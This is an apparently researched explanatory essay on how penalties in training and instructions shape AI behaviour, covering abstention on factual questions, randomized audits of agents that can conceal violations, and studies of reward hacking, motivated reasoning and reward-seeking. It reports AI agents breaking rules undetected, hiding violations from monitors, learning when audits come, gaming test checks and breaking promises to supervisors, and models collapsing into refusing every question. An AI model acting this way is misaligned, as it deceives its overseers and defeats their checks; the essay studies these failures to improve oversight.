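Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and the penalty in each question, so that a single model can adapt to different stakes. They later tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, worse than if they had abstained every time.

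In the same experiment, Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. With a penalty of 1 for each error, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. With no scoring rule in the question, it lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

In other tests, models have responded even less to the stated penalty. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, with penalties for wrong answers from 1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong.

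A model that abstains often may still be ignoring the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than 1 percentage point, when it should have raised it, so the models were responding to the wording rather than the threshold. Abstention had little room to rise above 91%, but it had plenty of room without the extra line, and the higher threshold still lowered it by 5.5 points.

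### Training with the penalty

A penalty for wrong answers can have a much larger effect in the training reward than in the instructions. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles with different penalties. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles but 60–95% of the hard ones. On competition mathematics, a larger model's errors fell from 11.4% with no penalty to 2.75% with a penalty of 10, while abstentions rose from almost none to 34%.

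At a penalty of 20, the logic-puzzle model refused every question, like a car that never leaves the depot. The best policy under that reward would still answer any puzzle with a better than 95% chance of success. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how training can miss this policy. If a model starts out answering nearly everything and loses points on average, training pushes it to answer less. Because the same internal parameters govern its behaviour on many questions, it also stops answering some that it can solve. As answers become rare, training produces less and less signal that could bring them back. The usual safeguard, a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, also produces less of this signal. Meanwhile, average reward climbs from below zero towards zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement.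 In the paper's experiments, it took no more than ten training steps for models to stop answering questions they could still solve.

*KARL* (2026) found a similar collapse with a reward of 1 for correct answers, 0 for abstaining and −1 for errors. In a group of attempts where some abstain and the rest are wrong, the abstentions always score above the group's average. Once every attempt abstains, all the rewards are equal and learning stops. Rewards based only on correctness encouraged exploration and improved accuracy, but eliminated abstention.

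The training algorithm can also change the effective penalty. Suppose the model abstains in 15 of 16 attempts and answers in one. Because DeepSeek's method divides by the group's standard deviation, the lone answer gets a value of +3.9 if it is right and −3.9 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 100. Che and colleagues show that when answers are this rare, training behaves as if the penalty were always 1. A penalty of 4.5, meant to set the confidence threshold for answering at 82%, then sets it at 50%.

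One proposed repair is to make the model answer every question and report its confidence c, which earns a reward of 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is highest at c = p, so the model gains nothing by overstating or understating its confidence. A separate reward for correctness keeps it trying to answer well. The user can then choose the confidence threshold above which answers are shown, without retraining the model.

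*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compares training a model to abstain with a similar arrangement in which a separate checker decides which answers to release. None of the changes tested to the model's RL training gave a consistent gain, although the training used only 504 questions, against the 80,000 puzzles that Mohamadi and colleagues used. The checker, which was trained to estimate whether each answer was correct and released only those above the threshold, did better. On trivia questions, a filter based on the original model's own confidence released answers to 20.2% of questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The checker released answers to 30.9%, with 14.5% wrong. On a second set of questions, which neither the checker nor its confidence estimates had been fitted to, it scored below a policy of always abstaining. Moon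 found the same weakness in an external threshold at 75%. Moving the decision to abstain outside the model removes its incentive to guess, but the threshold works only where the confidence estimates are accurate.

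## Penalties that apply only when a violation is detected

A simulator registers every crash and an answer key identifies every wrong answer, so the penalties for these failures always apply. Rules about what an agent is authorised to do are harder to enforce, because an agent that breaks one loses reward only if a monitor (a program or a person reviewing its actions) detects the violation.

### The enforcement calculation

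Suppose a coding agent has a 30% chance of fixing a fault within the rules, and a 60% chance if it uses a database that it has no permission to open. A fix earns 10 points either way. Write q for the chance that the violation succeeds, R for the reward for success, d for the chance of detection, S for the sanction, and B for the expected return from staying within the rules. Breaking the rule has the higher expected return when

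qR − dS > B

Here B is 0.3 × 10, or 3. If the monitor detects one violation in ten and the sanction is 20, the violation is worth 6 − 2 = 4, which is more than the agent can earn by complying. Doubling the sanction reduces the violation's value to 2, so complying becomes the better option. But if the agent can then halve the chance of detection by concealing what it did, the violation is worth 4 again.

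| Chance of detection | Sanction | Return from violating | Return from complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 4 | 3 |
| 10% | 40 | 2 | 3 |
| 5% | 40 | 4 | 3 |

In this example the sanction must exceed 3/d to deter the agent. That threshold is 30 if the monitor detects one violation in ten and 300 if it detects one in a hundred. If it detects none, no sanction is large enough.

The economist Gary Becker applied this reasoning to crime in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). If people break the law when the gain exceeds the expected punishment, a government can inspect less often as long as it punishes more severely. This has limits with people, who can't pay fines larger than their wealth and may refuse a job that exposes them to such fines. Gans and Holden (2026) point out in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that these limits disappear with an AI agent, because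 the provider (the company that sets the agent's objective) can make the sanction as large as it likes. But the provider still has to act on evidence that the agent may be able to alter.

### Why more auditing can leave violations better hidden

In Gans and Holden's model, an agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action. If it chooses the unauthorised one, it also decides how much effort to put into concealment. More effort lowers the chance of detection but also reduces the agent's payoff. The provider audits attempts at random.

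Suppose the sanction is 20 points and an audit always finds an unconcealed violation. By giving up 3 points, an agent can conceal a violation and reduce the chance that an audit finds it to 20%. Two agents each expect 3 points from complying. The weaker one succeeds in 60% of its violations, so before any sanction it gains 3 points by violating instead of complying. The stronger one succeeds in 90% and gains 6. The table shows each agent's best choice and how much it gains over complying.

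| | 10% of attempts audited | 30% of attempts audited |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent | violates openly (+1) | complies |
| Stronger agent | violates openly (+4) | violates and conceals (+1.8) |
| Chance of catching a violation | 10% | 6% |

If each agent makes 1,000 attempts, tripling the audits halves the number of violations, from 2,000 to 1,000. The number the provider detects falls from 200 to 60, so anyone who counts only detected violations will think the problem has shrunk by 70%.

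Gans and Holden prove that the first part of this pattern holds generally. Stronger auditing deters some agents, but those that still commit violations conceal more, because avoiding detection is worth more when audits are frequent. Their chance of being caught can then fall, though it doesn't always. Each of these agents can also do more harm to other people, since concealment may itself do damage.

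The 3 points lost by concealing a violation matter a great deal here. Gans and Holden note that an agent may lose nothing when it conceals a violation using the provider's own resources. If the stronger agent could conceal without losing points, it would gain 2 points by violating even if the provider audited every attempt.

### When rare audits are enough

The model also shows how frequent audits must be. Let g be the agent's gain from violating before any sanction, c the cost of concealment, and δ the chance that an audit finds the violation despite the concealment. Violating does not pay if the audit rate a satisfies

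a ≥ (g − c) / (δ × S)

for every level of concealment open to the agent. For the stronger agent, an open violation requires an audit rate of 6/20, or 30%, and a concealed one requires 3/(0.2 × 20), or 75%. The provider must therefore audit three attempts in four. If it raises the sanction to 15,000, auditing one attempt in a thousand is enough.

Gans and Holden show that rare random audits can deter every type of agent in this way, including those with the most to gain, under three conditions. One is that some evidence of the violation must survive attempts to conceal it. If the stronger agent could erase all the evidence for 3 points, δ would be zero and the required audit rate would be infinite, whatever the sanction.

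The agent must also be unable to learn in advance whether an audit is coming. If it can find out by giving up 1 point, it will violate only when there is no audit, for an average gain of (1 − a) × 6 − 1. This is positive unless the provider audits at least five attempts in six. The size of the sanction makes no difference, because the agent never incurs it. The problem is worst when audits are rare and sanctions are severe, because an agent that knows the schedule can violate almost all the time.

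Finally, the provider must be able to scale the sanction, not just withdraw the reward for the task. If the sanction were limited to the 10 points at stake, the stronger agent's required audit rate would be 150%. Jin, Sokol and Wagman, in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, find a related problem in a model of regulated companies. When sanctions are capped, a company that is caught may pay to redesign its violation so that the regulator has to detect it again, and may keep doing so indefinitely.

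A large sanction in the reward function may not satisfy this condition. Gans and Holden caution that a nominal sanction need not change how an agent ranks its actions. This could happen with DeepSeek's training method, which scores each attempt by its distance from the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. A rare penalty then has much the same effect whatever its size. Suppose that in a group of 16 attempts, eight violate the rule and earn 6 points each, while eight comply and earn 3. Without an audit, each violation scores +1 and each compliant attempt −1, so training makes violations more likely. At an audit rate of one in a thousand, fewer than one such group in a hundred contains an audited violation, and that attempt scores −3.9 whether the sanction is 15,000 points or 15 million. Training would still favour violations on average, even though the smaller sanction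 already gives a violation an expected return of 6 − 15 = −9. Without the division by the standard deviation, the size of the sanction would matter, but training would have to run for a long time to include enough audits.

A provider can also make the agent averse to uncertain scores. Suppose the provider picks one of two graders at random. A violation scores 12 with the first and 2 with the second, which can expose it, while the authorised action scores 6 with both. A risk-neutral agent prefers the violation, which averages 7, but a sufficiently averse agent prefers the certain 6. Gans and Holden show that aversion can deter the violation only if, after subtracting what the agent loses by concealing it, the violation scores below the authorised action with the grader that would expose it. If it scored 7 with the second grader, no amount of aversion would help. Greater aversion can also lead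 agents that still violate to conceal more.

### When stopping earns nothing

The incentive is worst on a task that has no authorised solution. If the agent stops, it earns nothing. If it tries a violation and detection only forfeits the reward, its expected return is

q(1 − d)R

which cannot be negative. An attempt that costs the agent nothing is therefore never worse than stopping, and it is strictly better if it has any chance of both succeeding and escaping detection. Even with a 1% chance of success and a 99% chance of detection, a reward of 10 gives an expected return of 0.001. Gans and Holden argue that the agents in the Hugging Face incident faced this kind of choice, since the worst sanction they anticipated was disqualification.

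Giving an agent credit for reporting that the task can't be done within the rules can make stopping the better choice. With q = 0.6, d = 0.1 and R = 10, an attempt that carries no sanction is worth 5.4, so the agent does better by stopping if the credit is more than 5.4. If detection also brings a sanction of 20, the attempt is worth 3.4, and any credit above 3.4 is enough.

Credit for stopping also reduces the incentive to conceal violations, which auditing increases. If the stronger agent can earn 6 points by stopping, its gain from violating falls from 6 to 3, only just enough to offset the points it would lose by concealing the violation. The required audit rate falls from 75% to 15%. Credit works even if concealment would erase all the evidence. Gans and Holden relate the idea to a 2009 paper by Nussim and Tabbach, which showed that better legal alternatives reduce both crime and efforts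 to avoid detection.

It is hard to decide when to reward an agent for stopping. An agent that can always get 6 points by stopping will abandon any task it has less than a 60% chance of finishing honestly. The provider can avoid this by rewarding stopping only when it knows that no authorised solution exists, as with tasks it deliberately made impossible, but on ordinary work it often will not know whether one exists.

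Once an agent has broken a rule, the provider would like it to stop and report what it did. A lenient fine encourages reporting but does less to deter the original violation. Suppose breaking into a system gives an agent an advantage worth 4 points, and carrying on afterwards exposes it to an expected sanction of 2. The fine for a reported break-in must be more than 4 to deter it but less than 2 to make reporting worthwhile, so no single fine does both. Gans and Holden propose a separate, larger sanction for continuing. If that raises the expected sanction for carrying on to 6, a fine of 5 both deters the break-in and makes reporting the better choice afterwards. This works only if the agent cannot easily continue without leaving evidence.

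### Why training may turn rules into obstacles

Gans and Holden consider what an agent that understands its incentives would do, while *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) examines what kind of agent such incentives produce. Baum analyses training in which an agent earns reward for accomplishing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation.

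An agent can use a safety rule to work out what the developers want. For example, if it is told not to open one customer's records, it might infer that it should leave other customers' records alone too. It can also use the rule to predict which actions may bring a penalty. Baum argues that when violating a rule has a higher expected reward than complying, even after penalties, training can favour agents that use the rule only to avoid penalties. Such an agent may understand the rule and still try to get round it.

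Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* that punishing an AI for lying and stealing looks the same to the AI as punishing it for getting caught. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) develops this argument by comparing an agent that always complies with one that complies only where a monitor would notice a violation. Suppose an agent faces 100 tasks and can tell that a monitor will catch every violation on 80 of them and none on the other 20. Complying on a task earns 3 points and violating earns 6, less any sanction.

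| Policy | Total reward, sanction = 20 | Total reward, sanction = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 300 | 300 |
| Always violate | −1,000 | −159,400 |
| Violate only where the monitor will not notice | 360 | 360 |

A policy that breaks the rules only when violations will go undetected is never penalised, so making the penalty a hundred times larger does not change the agent's behaviour. Developers who find an unmonitored case and start penalising it will remove those violations, but *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* argues that each such fix also gives the agent more information about what the monitor detects.

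Baum expects training to distort an agent's reasoning as well, so that the agent starts from a desired conclusion and looks for ways to justify it (motivated reasoning). An outcome-only reward reinforces every step of a successful run, including the reasoning. If an agent reasons that a rule probably does not apply, breaks it undetected and completes the task, training makes both the violation and that reasoning more likely.

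Separate training in good behaviour may not correct this. Baum argues that if an agent can tell this alignment training apart from task training, it can learn to respect the rules only during alignment training. It may then explain a safety rule correctly in conversation and break it during a task.

### How well the assumptions hold

The argument assumes that training makes an agent act as if it were maximising its reward. Yoshua Bengio (2026), in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, defends this as a useful way to predict behaviour, without supposing that the agent is conscious or has human-like intentions. The evidence on what agents learn is mixed. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) found that training on task reward sharply increased profitable violations, while vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, found that RL training did not increase reward-seeking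 in the open model Olmo 3.

It also assumes that undetected violations are rewarded often enough to shape the policy. In the 100-task example, always complying receives a sixth less reward than the conditional policy, so training clearly favours the latter. If only one task in a thousand offered an opportunity for an undetected violation, the difference would be about 0.1%. An agent might then learn to always comply, because that is easier to learn than a rule with rare exceptions. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* acknowledges that such biases towards one policy over another matter when rewards are nearly equal, but argues that pressure to finish the task then favours conditional policies.

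Agents sometimes break rules that they have read and understood. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) placed persistent agents in realistic work environments with a rule written in the documentation. In 99.1% of the 1,016 violations, the rule had appeared in the agent's tool results, nearly always before it began the work. In 87 of 98 cases that the researchers examined more closely, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before acting. The most common reason for overriding the rule, given in 83% of violations, was the user's goal. One agent noted that the documents allowed a procedure only for payments that a bank had returned, and used it anyway. This fits Baum's description, but it does not show that RL was the cause, since an agent could also learn to put the user's goal first by imitating human writing.

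*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found that confusion about priorities can explain a lot of cheating. Seven models worked on coding tasks in which a test contradicted the specification. Two Claude models followed the specification without prompting. The other five cheated in 88% of episodes, sometimes reasoning that the tests were "the source of truth" or that the ban on cheating covered only normal cases. When the researchers added one sentence saying which instruction took priority, no model cheated in 280 episodes, and in 279 the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict. If these models had regarded every rule as an obstacle, a clearer instruction should have made much less difference. However, the experiment does not rule out that the added sentence changed what the models expected a grader to reward.

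The evidence for motivated reasoning is more direct. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) describes an experiment in which models were given a constitution (a written set of principles) and then trained with RL on tasks that rewarded behaviour conflicting with it. A second language model acted as judge and rated how genuine the reasoning was on a scale from 1 to 5. As training progressed, the models followed the constitution less on every task, and the judge rated more of their reasoning as motivated. Because the conflict was built into the training, the result shows that rewards can produce such reasoning, but not how often ordinary training does.

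Baum's prediction that more training can make agents less safe is harder to test. It applies only where training gives an agent practice at evading its monitor. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks than earlier ones. The report is evidence against the idea that every new generation of models behaves worse, but it does not settle Baum's prediction, because developers change many things between models besides the amount of training, and a test for cheating counts only the cheating it detects.

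### Better penalties or a different kind of training

Both analyses imply that larger sanctions do not deter violations that are never detected. They differ on how much a provider can achieve by improving the system of penalties. Gans and Holden think this can work if the evidence lasts, the audits are unpredictable and the sanctions are large enough. In the 100-task example, the conditional policy earns the most because the agent knows which tasks the monitor covers. If the monitor instead checked a random 80 of the 100 tasks, the agent could not tell which ones would be checked, and always complying would earn the most. Where evidence will not last, Gans and Holden turn to giving credit for stopping and making concealment harder or less worthwhile.

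These measures have not been tested in practice. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, suggests that companies keep activity logs where the agent has no permission to change them, but notes that Gans and Holden tested no controls on a working company network.

Baum accepts that better monitors help but doubts that they are enough. Each improvement gives the agent a new monitor to learn to evade, and if an agent can cause major harm, even one failure may be unacceptable. Baum wants a method under which more training makes an agent safer. Credit for stopping partly avoids this objection, because it can make compliance the better choice even when the monitor detects nothing. But the credit has to be worth more than the violation, and a credit that large would encourage the agent to give up on tasks it could finish honestly.

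A commenter on Byrnes's post raises a difficulty for proposals to replace penalties on behaviour. Byrnes criticises rewards based on what an AI visibly does, and the commenter asks whether the same criticism applies to an imperfect reward based on what happens inside the AI. An agent might learn to produce the right internal signs just as it learns to produce the right behaviour.

In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) tried using a monitor without a penalty. They warn that penalising detected cheating can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses, so a monitor that works early in training may fail later. Their method confines what the model learns from detected cheating to a designated set of parameters and deletes those parameters after training. In their experiments, this could also remove cheating that the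 monitor had not detected, while the model still learned the intended task. They used small models and simple monitors, so it is unclear whether the method would work on an agent capable of breaking into another company's systems.

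## Whether trained agents take on the incentives in their reward

A reward function can rank a dangerous action first without any agent ever taking that action. Getting from the reward to the behaviour requires four premises:

1. The risky action scores higher than the alternatives.
2. The agent tries the action during training.
3. Training makes the action more likely.
4. The habit carries over to situations outside training.

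The argument fails if any one of these is false, and each faces a different objection.

### When a risky action scores best

A badly designed reward does not always make a harmful action the highest-scoring one. The CaRL reward took only one point from a car for crashing, but the car drove fairly carefully because finishing the route earned more. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this more widely in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using nine flawed rewards across four simulated tasks: directing traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. They trained agents on each flawed reward, then scored them with a second reward that represented what the designer wanted. This second score fell in five of the nine cases. In one of the others, the flawed reward for the Atari game rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as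 little as possible. Larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, so they also earned more points in the ordinary game.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* avoids this uncertainty by building tasks in which breaking a rule provably earns more reward. Each task comes with two recorded solutions, one that finishes the job within the rules and one that breaks them, and the second must earn more than any compliant solution could. In the main task, an agent must finish a list of computing jobs by a deadline. It can do some of the work itself and send some to an external service, but its instructions cap the number of requests. The service keeps answering after the agent passes the cap, so an agent that ignores the cap can finish more work and earn more reward.

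Nobody knows how many ordinary training tasks are like this. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* predicts that large training sets will inevitably include some, but gives no estimate. Training can also reinforce a risky action that isn't the best one possible, because it compares the agent's attempts with one another. If an honest repair would earn full marks but the agent never manages one, a cheat that earns half marks is its best attempt.

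### Whether the agent tries it

Training can reinforce only actions the agent takes, so an action can be too rare or too difficult to be reinforced, however large its reward. Suppose an agent takes a risky action in one attempt in a thousand, and training includes 2,048 attempts, as one run in *Shortcuts and Boundaries* did. The chance that the action appears at least once is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁴⁸, or about 87%. If the agent takes the action once in a million attempts, the chance is 0.2%.

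Pan and colleagues showed how this protection can disappear as agents become more capable. One of their flawed rewards was for a high average speed on a highway, when the designer wanted short journeys. The agent controlled cars joining from a ramp. Agents with small networks merged these cars into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp and never let them join. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to make room, but it lengthened the average journey because some cars never arrived.

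Pan and colleagues varied the size of their networks by factors of a hundred to ten thousand. In four of the nine cases, the designer's score fell suddenly once the agent passed a certain level of capability, so tests on smaller agents would have given little warning.

Later work on language models confirms that RL can find unintended shortcuts, though it offers less evidence on whether they appear suddenly. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, models had to work out a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". After RL, they instead listed each train's direction, which satisfied a checker that looked only at the individual answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) notes that METR, which tests AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. But the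 report covered by Cawley found that the newest models cheat far less on complex tasks than earlier ones. More capable models can find shortcuts more easily, but developers can also train models not to use them.

When violations first appear during training, training may have amplified a habit the model already had. On nine versions of the computing task in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, the model kept to the cap in all 36 attempts before training and broke it in 32 of 36 afterwards. These nine versions were the ones on which the model had kept to the cap in four attempts out of four, and a model that breaks a rule one time in five has a 41% chance of keeping to it four times in a row.

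### What training reinforces

RL by definition makes rewarded actions more likely, so an agent that tries a risky action and is rewarded for it should take that action more often. GRPO, DeepSeek's RL algorithm, can amplify a small difference in reward because it divides by the spread of scores across a group of attempts at the same task. A serious objection is that real training also includes ordinary tasks, clear instructions and penalties, which might outweigh a few tasks that reward violations.

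*Shortcuts and Boundaries* tested this with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, using DeepSeek's training method. The instructions always stated the rules. One copy of the model learned from the task reward alone, which for the computing task measured the work completed. Another copy received

reward = task reward − λ × I

where I is 1 if the agent committed any violation during the attempt and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty, set at 1. A violation still counted if the agent corrected it later. The penalty makes complying the better choice if λ is larger than the difference between the best reward with a violation and the best reward without one. In one pair of attempts, the model completed 0.708 of the work with 9 requests under a tight cap, and all of it with 17 requests when the cap was higher. If those were the best possible results, any penalty above 0.292 would have been enough.

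The paper compared the models on 24 versions of the computing task, each with a tight cap and a higher one, and ran each version twice. The jobs, deadline and task reward were the same under both caps.

| | Before training | After task training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished without a violation, tight cap | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Broke the rules, tight cap | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
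| Average work completed, tight cap | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Average work completed, higher cap | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

All three models reached the minimum goal in every attempt under the tight cap, so the task-trained model did not need to break the rules to do so. It also became better at the job, completing almost all the work when the higher cap permitted more requests. A developer who measured only completed work would have judged the training successful.

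In one task, an agent had to repair software and publish proof that it worked. Its reward depended on its own reports, and it could change the checks or submit an out-of-date report. The model committed a violation in 1 of 48 attempts before task training and in all 48 afterwards. Its reported score approached the maximum, but the amount of real repair fell from 0.926 to 0.208, even with broader permissions.

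Mixing in tasks where violations did not increase the reward slowed the habit's development but did not prevent it. When violations increased the reward in only 25% of the training tasks, 18.8% of the model's attempts under the tight cap used a violation to get more reward than any compliant attempt could. The figure was 81.3% after the same amount of training on tasks where violations always increased the reward. With longer training on the 25% mixture, the figure rose from 18.8% to 97.9%.

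Rules still had some effect on the task-trained model. When the instructions banned all external requests, it committed profitable violations in 2 of 48 attempts, or 10 of 48 with different wording. Under the tight cap, the corresponding figures were 38 and 30. Some of this difference may arise because the model treats going slightly over a limit as more acceptable than ignoring a ban.

Adding the penalty after the habit had formed worked less well than including it from the start. The model still broke the tight cap in 34 of 48 attempts, compared with 44 for a copy that continued training on task reward alone. The environment also recorded every violation, an advantage that sanctions often lack in practice. With imperfect detection, the problems described in the previous section would return. Each result comes from a single trained model, so repeating the training could give different figures.

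It is still hard to predict which habits a more varied training run will strengthen. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, proposes a framework in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) for measuring the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The organisation argues that developers need such measurements to address the cause of misbehaviour.

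### Whether the habit carries over

A model can learn a trick that works only in the setting where it was trained. For example, a coding agent can cheat one kind of test suite by marking difficult tests as "skip", but that trick is useless for handling patient records or trading shares.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* found that habits from training on resource limits carried over unevenly to a new kind of task, in which models had to finish some computing work and publish a correct file. During the task, the owner changed the validation rule and the conditions for approval, so earlier test reports and approvals no longer counted. The original model finished without a violation in 67% of attempts, the task-trained model in 53% and the safety-trained model in 89%. All three completed all the work, so the difference was in how often they published with outdated evidence.

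On a harder version, where permission to use an outside service also changed during the task, the figures were 42%, 45% and 56%. Here task training did not make the model less compliant, and the safety-trained model still broke the rules in almost half of its attempts. In another test, a model was trained to exploit other kinds of reporting task. On a new kind, it went from no violations before that training to 2 in 24 attempts after it, and neither violation earned more reward than an honest solution could.

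Training on one form of cheating can also lead to other kinds of misconduct. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports cases of this, including a version of the open model Olmo-7b that was among the most misaligned in the study. The amount and severity of misconduct varied with how the researchers introduced the model to reward hacking.

Habits can also spread from one model to another. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, Koghuashvili (2026) began with a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained to prefer gambles to guaranteed outcomes. This model sometimes rationalised breaking a rule that required the guaranteed option. Koghuashvili then trained six student copies of the original Qwen model to imitate the written reasoning and answers of either the gambling model or the original. The three kinds of training data were dilemmas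 in which either choice was allowed, dilemmas in which a rule required the guaranteed option, and a mixture of 90% everyday tasks and 10% dilemmas with that rule.

Student models that imitated the gambling model also learned to rationalise breaking the rule. This could happen even when their training data came only from dilemmas in which either choice was allowed, so no example showed a violation. Koghuashvili found the same effect in two other model families, Gemma and Llama. The students never received a reward for gambling, so checking a model's own reward function may not reveal the source of its risk-taking.

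A study of Google's Gemini suggests that removing suspicious training examples may not stop this kind of transfer. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) traced Gemini's confusion about dates, and its blackmail in one highly contrived test, largely to the model whose answers it had learned to imitate. For some small sets of prompts, removing the prompts from training did not eliminate the behaviour, but replacing the answers with a different model's did.

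### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner objected to the common inference that because reward shapes an agent, the agent wants reward. He argued that reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. An agent that earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin may become inclined to pick up rubbish without having any concept of reward. Turner therefore saw no reason to assume that a trained agent would try to seize control of its reward signal. Training would reinforce that aim only if the agent had tried something like it and earned reward for it.

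In a well-known experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that, during training, always lay at the right-hand end of a video-game level. The agent learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there. This habit had earned it reward, but the agent was pursuing neither the coin nor the reward.

The four premises are compatible with Turner's view. A delivery vehicle can learn to set out on icy mornings without knowing that it is being scored. But it matters whether an agent has learned a habit or become a reward-seeker, because the two would behave differently in new situations. A habit is most likely to appear where the situation resembles training. A reward-seeker can work out what a new grader will probably reward, so it may commit violations it has never practised. It may also follow every rule as long as it believes someone is rewarding compliance.

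Many models probably lie somewhere in between. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) describes a framework in which rewarding a behaviour makes the agent better at it and strengthens the motive behind it at the expense of other motives. A commenter on *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* thinks the evidence is against models caring purely about reward, but supports the idea that RL makes capable models at least partly devoted to scoring well. The commenter suggests that OpenAI's o3 wanted to "solve the task" only in certain kinds of coding work.

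### Measuring reward-seeking

Whenever a grader rewards doing the task, an agent that wants to do the task behaves the same as one that wants to please the grader. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished between these motives by changing what models believed about the grader. Stating the grader's preference in the instructions would not have worked well, because models often recognise such statements as a test.

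The researchers instead trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one set, the automated grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred another. A second set reversed the two preferences. The documents described only what each party liked and never showed an AI system acting on it. Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of a model on each set and measured

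gap = (rate of style A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B) − (rate of style A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A)

If the first copy writes in style A 90% of the time and the second 30% of the time, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. The documents need to give the grader and the users opposing preferences, because if they mentioned only the grader, a model might assume that users had the same preference and change its style to please them.

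The styles were harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Højmark and colleagues also put the grader in conflict with OpenAI's leadership, and with an invented European law that they expected to matter little. To check the method, they trained three models, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model was trained to please. On three other tests, the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader, which may mean that its training had not fully worked.

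The main experiment used four copies of o3 saved at different stages of an RL run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour over each other party grew as training went on, while gaps between the other parties changed much less. The grader's gap clearly grew on short programming tasks and on a test about keeping promises, but results were mixed on two of the other main tests.

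Højmark and colleagues then replaced the coding styles with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the work.

| How often the model broke its promise | Early in RL | Late in RL |
|---|---|---|
| Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Documents say the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

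The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. The late copy already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading the documents, so the largest effect came from teaching it that honesty is rewarded. A test of whether the model would falsify records for a regulator showed a similar pattern. Good behaviour that depends on a model's belief about the grader could disappear when that belief changes.

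A commenter on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* recalls that people who read the late model's reasoning often called it "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker" and so found it less concerning. An agent that cares only about its score on the current task may have little reason to make long-term plans, but the promise test shows that it can still deceive its supervisor to get that score.

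Models that had learned to cheat on software tests were also more sensitive to the grader's preferences. The average gap for one coding style was 33 points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, it rose only from 2 to 15. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary for OpenAI's alignment blog, stresses that neither reward hacking nor reward-seeking implies the other. A model can repeat a narrow trick without considering its grader, while a reward-seeker can behave well if it expects good behaviour to earn reward.

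The evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary RL comes from one run of one model, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on invented documents could also change a model in ways unrelated to its beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues found that differences between the sets of documents could not explain why the gap was larger in later copies, since every copy was trained on the same ones. They also tested whether later copies were simply better at learning from the documents, and concluded that this did not adequately explain the change.

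### The attempt to repeat the result on Olmo 3

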